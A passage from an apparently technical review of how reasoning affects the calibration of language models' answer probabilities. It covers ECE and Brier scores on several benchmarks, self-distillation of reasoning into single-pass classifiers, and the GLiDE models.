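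Li and Wagle's ECE of 0.042 after 4,096 tokens seems to contradict this, but a low ECE is easy to get when nearly every answer is right. A model that is always completely certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the two should be read together:

| Model and questions | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA, before reinforcement learning | 23.0% | 0.210 |
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA, after reinforcement learning | 18.2% | 0.170 |
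| Qwen3.5-4B, JevBench, no reasoning | 18.6% | 0.057 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, JevBench, limit 1,024 | 10.8% | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, JevBench, limit 2,048 | 8.2% | 0.066 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, JevBench, limit 4,096 | 5.2% | 0.042 |

On JevBench, the ECE is far below the error rate both without reasoning and with a 1,024-token reasoning limit, so the model's confidence is informative. At the two higher limits, the ECE is close to the error rate, which is the ECE of a model that is certain of every answer. The model still has some doubt at 4,096 tokens, where its Brier score is 0.078. If it were certain of every answer, including the 12 wrong ones, the score would be 2 × 0.052 = 0.104.

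The main difference between the two settings is probably the cut-off. Reasoning that is cut off early may contain no conclusion to copy, so the model still has to weigh the options when the program reads the probabilities. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the reasoning was unfinished for 59 of the 231 items, including 11 of the 12 errors. Li and Wagle also report that the readout consistently matched the option that the reasoning had reached, as Yaldiz and colleagues would predict. Separate calibration figures for finished and unfinished reasoning would largely settle whether the cut-off explains the difference. The questions also differ. Yaldiz and colleagues used everyday knowledge and content moderation, where reasoning can easily end in a confident answer that the dataset counts as wrong.

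Several methods preserve some of the model's uncertainty after reasoning. Geuter and colleagues averaged the probabilities from before and after reasoning, and their calibration score did not fall. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the model to give all options equal probability at the answer token whenever its reasoning had led to a wrong answer. For Qwen3-4B, this lowered the ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.170 to 0.129, but also lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions not used in training, the ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.019 and accuracy rose slightly.

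It may be better to have the model write down the chance of an event as a number, since Qwen3.8-27B's written estimates were nearly exact after reasoning in the experiment with hidden labels. If the label probabilities had been read after the same reasoning, nearly all the probability might well have been on the most likely label, although Duan and colleagues didn't test that.

### Training one pass to match the reasoning

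Reasoning can also serve as training material, so that the model no longer has to write it out for each decision. Duan and colleagues call their version Reasoning-to-Readout Self-Distillation. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's output, and here both are the same model, with and without reasoning:

1. The model reasons about a training question twice, independently.
2. After each chain of reasoning, the program adds "The correct answer is (" and reads the probabilities of the option letters.
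3. The average of the two sets of probabilities, $\bar q$, becomes the target.
4. The model sees the question without any reasoning and learns to give the target probabilities in its first answer token.

Leaving out the weights for different question types and an extra term for ratings, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \bar q_k \log p_k + \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \parallel p)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution from the model being trained and $p_0$ is the distribution from the original model. The second part is a KL penalty that keeps $p$ close to $p_0$. Its weight is small, usually 0.05.

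The targets contain no labelled answers, so any question with a list of options can be used for training. A help desk could use its old messages without anyone sorting them first. It would still want some labelled messages for testing. Duan and colleagues used a separate development set to decide which version of each model to keep.

They applied the method to two Qwen models and compared the results on JEVal:

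| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, written answer, no reasoning | 61.4% | 0.253 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, written answer, with reasoning | 70.7% | 0.172 | 0.489 |
| SII-Decision-4B, one pass | 71.9% | 0.084 | 0.383 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written answer, no reasoning | 73.8% | 0.170 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written answer, with reasoning | 79.5% | 0.101 | 0.319 |
| SII-Decision-27B, one pass | 79.2% | 0.015 | 0.279 |
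| Jev | 78.4% | 0.053 | 0.287 |

Both trained models are about as accurate in a single pass as their originals are with reasoning. On one H100 GPU, the median decision takes 59 milliseconds for the 4B model and 112 milliseconds for the 27B model. The table overstates the gain from training because the originals had to write out their answers and probabilities. Compared with the untrained readout of Qwen3.8-27B, which is a fairer baseline, training added about seven points on newly written questions.

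The 27B model's ECE is the lowest of all 25 configurations, which is surprising if the answer token's probabilities after reasoning are so close to 0 or 1. Averaging the two chains probably helps, because if one ends in "billing, 0.99" and the other in "account access, 0.99", the target is an even split. The student's input also leaves out the reasoning, so when similar questions lead to different conclusions, the student does best by spreading its probability across them. The 4B model is less well calibrated, which Duan and colleagues attribute to its weaker teacher, the 4B model itself.

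Training a model to answer in a single pass replaces some kinds of reasoning better than others. The 27B model recovered most of the gain from reasoning on several benchmarks for recognising intents, emotions and harmful requests, where reasoning mostly weighs the evidence for each option. It recovered a quarter of the gain or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where the model has to work out intermediate results. So this kind of training suits a help desk that routes messages, but applying a rule such as "refund only if the customer complained within 30 days of the second charge" may still need written reasoning.

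Development scores rose steadily as the training set grew to 39,279 questions, the number used for the 27B model, but a larger set of 48,358 brought no further gain. The larger set included questions that the model had written itself and could already answer without reasoning, so it had little to learn from them.

Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, use reasoning more sparingly. Their teacher is also built on Qwen3.8-27B, but they use its probabilities after reasoning only when its direct answer has a confidence below 0.8. The target is then the average of its probabilities with and without reasoning. Unlike Duan and colleagues, they also train on labelled answers and use several other teachers, with more than 1.6 million questions in total.

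GLiDE V1.2, a 27B model, scored 71.5 on the hidden questions of the Hugging Face Decision Index, a public leaderboard, where Jev scored 60.2. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.020, compared with 0.080 for Jev. It gave 68% of its answers with a confidence of at least 0.80, and 95% of those were right.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the reasoning, because Allahyar and colleagues report no version trained without the reasoning targets. Drex Max, a competitor with the same base model and the same two changes to the architecture, scored 66.6, so the training as a whole seems to add about five points. In a smaller experiment, replacing labelled answers with the teachers' probabilities raised accuracy from 88.4% to 89.2%, which is within the variation between training runs.
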